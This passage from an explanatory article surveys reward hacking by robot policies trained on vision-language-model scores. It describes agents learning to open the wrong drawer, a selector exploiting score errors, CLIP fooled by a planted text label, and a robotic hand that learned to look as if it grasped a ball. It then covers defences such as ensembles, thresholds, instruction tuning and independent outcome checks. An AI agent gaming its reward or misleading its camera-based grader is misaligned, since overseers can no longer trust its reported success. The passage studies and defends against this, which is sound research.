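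Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for ideal optimisation, in which each attempt becomes more probable in proportion to exp(r/β). Here r is the attempt's score, and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. When optimisation is weak, the share p(c) of attempts with outcome c changes according to

d log p(c) / d(1/β) = E[r | c] − E[r]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Robometer gave an average of 0.64 to successes (right drawer), 0.61 to wrong-object failures (wrong drawer) and 0.32 to all attempts. Both outcomes became more common, while attempts that achieved little became rarer. Under strong optimisation, the outcome with the highest individual scores takes over.

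An agent can exploit errors in the score even when its policy is frozen. In another set of experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the policy's weights and trained a small selector to choose which of 24 noise sequences the policy started from. Wrong-object failures rose in 11 of 20 training runs, and this happened with both LIV's image-text score and Robometer. In two of the Robometer runs on the drawer task, the selector concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences, and success fell. Lee et al. and Memmel et al. steered their real robots in a similar way.

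The problem also occurred on a real robot arm. In 120 attempts each, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the true signal and 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer.

### Written words and camera tricks

A scene can also fool the score without the agent searching for errors. In internet pictures, the words on a sign or package often match the caption, so CLIP has learned to read to some extent. OpenAI researchers showed in 2021 that a paper label reading "iPod" could make CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. Robots work among printed boxes and labelled drawers, so text could easily fool the score by accident. Someone could also fool it on purpose by leaving a note where the camera will see it.

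A label that stays in view whatever the robot does may raise every candidate's score by about the same amount, leaving the ranking unchanged. A label is more dangerous if only some actions bring it into view. A robot with a camera on its wrist might then raise its score just by pointing the camera at the label.

Camera angles can mislead people as well as models. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained with human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A model that judges images as well as a person does would not prevent this, but a second camera or a touch sensor might.

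Gao and colleagues distinguish such mistakes from cases where a policy actively manipulates its score. Their language models weren't capable enough to do that, and they warn that their formulas may fail for models that are. Training on the score would encourage an agent to fool a camera, but a frozen policy that has only learned to copy demonstrations has had no such training.

### Ensembles, thresholds and a limited search

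One defence is to average several scores. In the normal example, averaging three scores with independent errors raises the expected true value of the best of five from 0.82 to 1.01, and of the best of 40 from 1.53 to 1.87. CoVer-VLA similarly combines three verifiers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites earlier research in which ensembles reduced the harm from over-optimisation.

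Averaging scores does not remove errors they share. RoboReward's scores averaged 0.95 for both successes and wrong-object failures in the drawer task, so combining them with Robometer's would have helped little.

Another option is to reward an agent only when its score passes a high threshold. Huang and colleagues do this in a method called BiMI, which pays at most once per instruction:

r = max( 1[score ≥ q] − p, 0 )

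The bracket is 1 if the score reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise. The program subtracts p, the share of recent steps on which the instruction seemed complete, so the agent earns little from an instruction that always appears complete. The threshold comes from the scores of correct examples, so it limits how many real successes the reward misses but does not guarantee any particular rate of false positives.

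With the single-frame reward, BiMI raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 but lowered the Crafter score from 9.4 to 8.0. The best results came from combining BiMI with a bonus for exploring new places. In Montezuma's Revenge, the combination scored 0.267, compared with 0.174 for the bonus alone. In Minigrid, it scored 57.7, slightly above the 55.5 for the bonus alone. In Crafter, the agent still did worse than one with no extra rewards.

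A success threshold doesn't help when the wrong outcome scores as highly as the right one. Robometer's usual training method ends an episode once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, 89% of wrong-object failures exceeded this threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

A designer can also limit the search. Aouad and colleagues trained language reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the gain in true reward grew roughly as

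√( min{ log M, K } )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Beyond roughly K = log M, a harder search brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Since best-of-N uses a divergence of roughly log N, N could grow about in proportion to the amount of data. The constants will differ for robots, and a limit only slows reward hacking when the score favours the wrong object from the start. Wrong-object failures in the drawer task grew at every stage of training.

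### Tuning on demonstrations and failures

Gumbsch and colleagues fix the grader by rewriting its instruction, without changing its weights. They start with three successful demonstrations, or ten for a real robot, and cut each into clips that stop at different moments. Only clips that include the finished task count as successes. A second VLM studies the grader's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, and the program keeps it if the grader improves. The program makes up to 100 such attempts and repeats the whole process from several starting points. It maximises

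(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 · (share of finished clips accepted)

so avoiding false positives counts for far more than catching every success.

In a can-moving task, false positives fell from 26.1% to 0%, while the share of successes that the grader recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. These figures are probably optimistic because they come from the same clips that the program used to choose the instruction. But the agents also improved. In simulation, the new instructions raised success by up to 40%, and a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as with a hand-made success test. One instruction described a blue stick as red, apparently because the VLM perceived it that way. An instruction fitted so closely to one camera view may fail when the lighting or viewpoint changes.

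All the demonstrations show the right object, so the clips can teach the grader not to reward an unfinished task, but they never show a robot opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the right action performed on the wrong object. *SOLE-R1* gives another reason to include failures: agents exploited its grader's errors much more often when the grader was trained on expert videos, with reversed clips as the only failures.

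### Checking outcomes independently

Luo and colleagues also propose a check to run before any training:

1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed grader.
4. Reject the grader if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the outcomes they could replace.

The check was right in all nine of the researchers' full training studies, and they made seven of the predictions beforehand. In one task, the robot had to stack a red cube that stood near a decoy, and the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training on Robometer's score then raised wrong-object failures from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The check requires labelling 120 to 512 attempts, far fewer than the 5,040 in a single training run. It should also be useful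 for best-of-N, since selection also favours the highest-scoring candidates.

When a grader fails the check, Luo and colleagues correct its score in simulation. After each attempt, their program returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, re-renders the images and scores them, so a robot gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer. On the drawer task, training on the corrected score raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same as training on the true signal. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, versus 24.2% for policies trained on the uncorrected score.

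Two simpler corrections did not work. The first gave no reward whenever another object moved, which also penalised successful attempts that nudged a neighbouring drawer. The second subtracted the score for "open the upper drawer" from the score for the real instruction, which ranked wrong-object failures above successes. So contrasting the goal with a bad alternative, as in the driving example, helps only if the model can distinguish the two.

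A robot outside a simulator can't restore the scene and take another picture, so it needs some other source of information about what it has done. *SOLE-R1* recommends external constraints and monitoring on physical robots, even with its own, more robust grader. In the drawer task, a sensor on each drawer would be enough. For tasks without such a sensor, a person could review a sample of the videos and record which object the robot moved and whether it succeeded.
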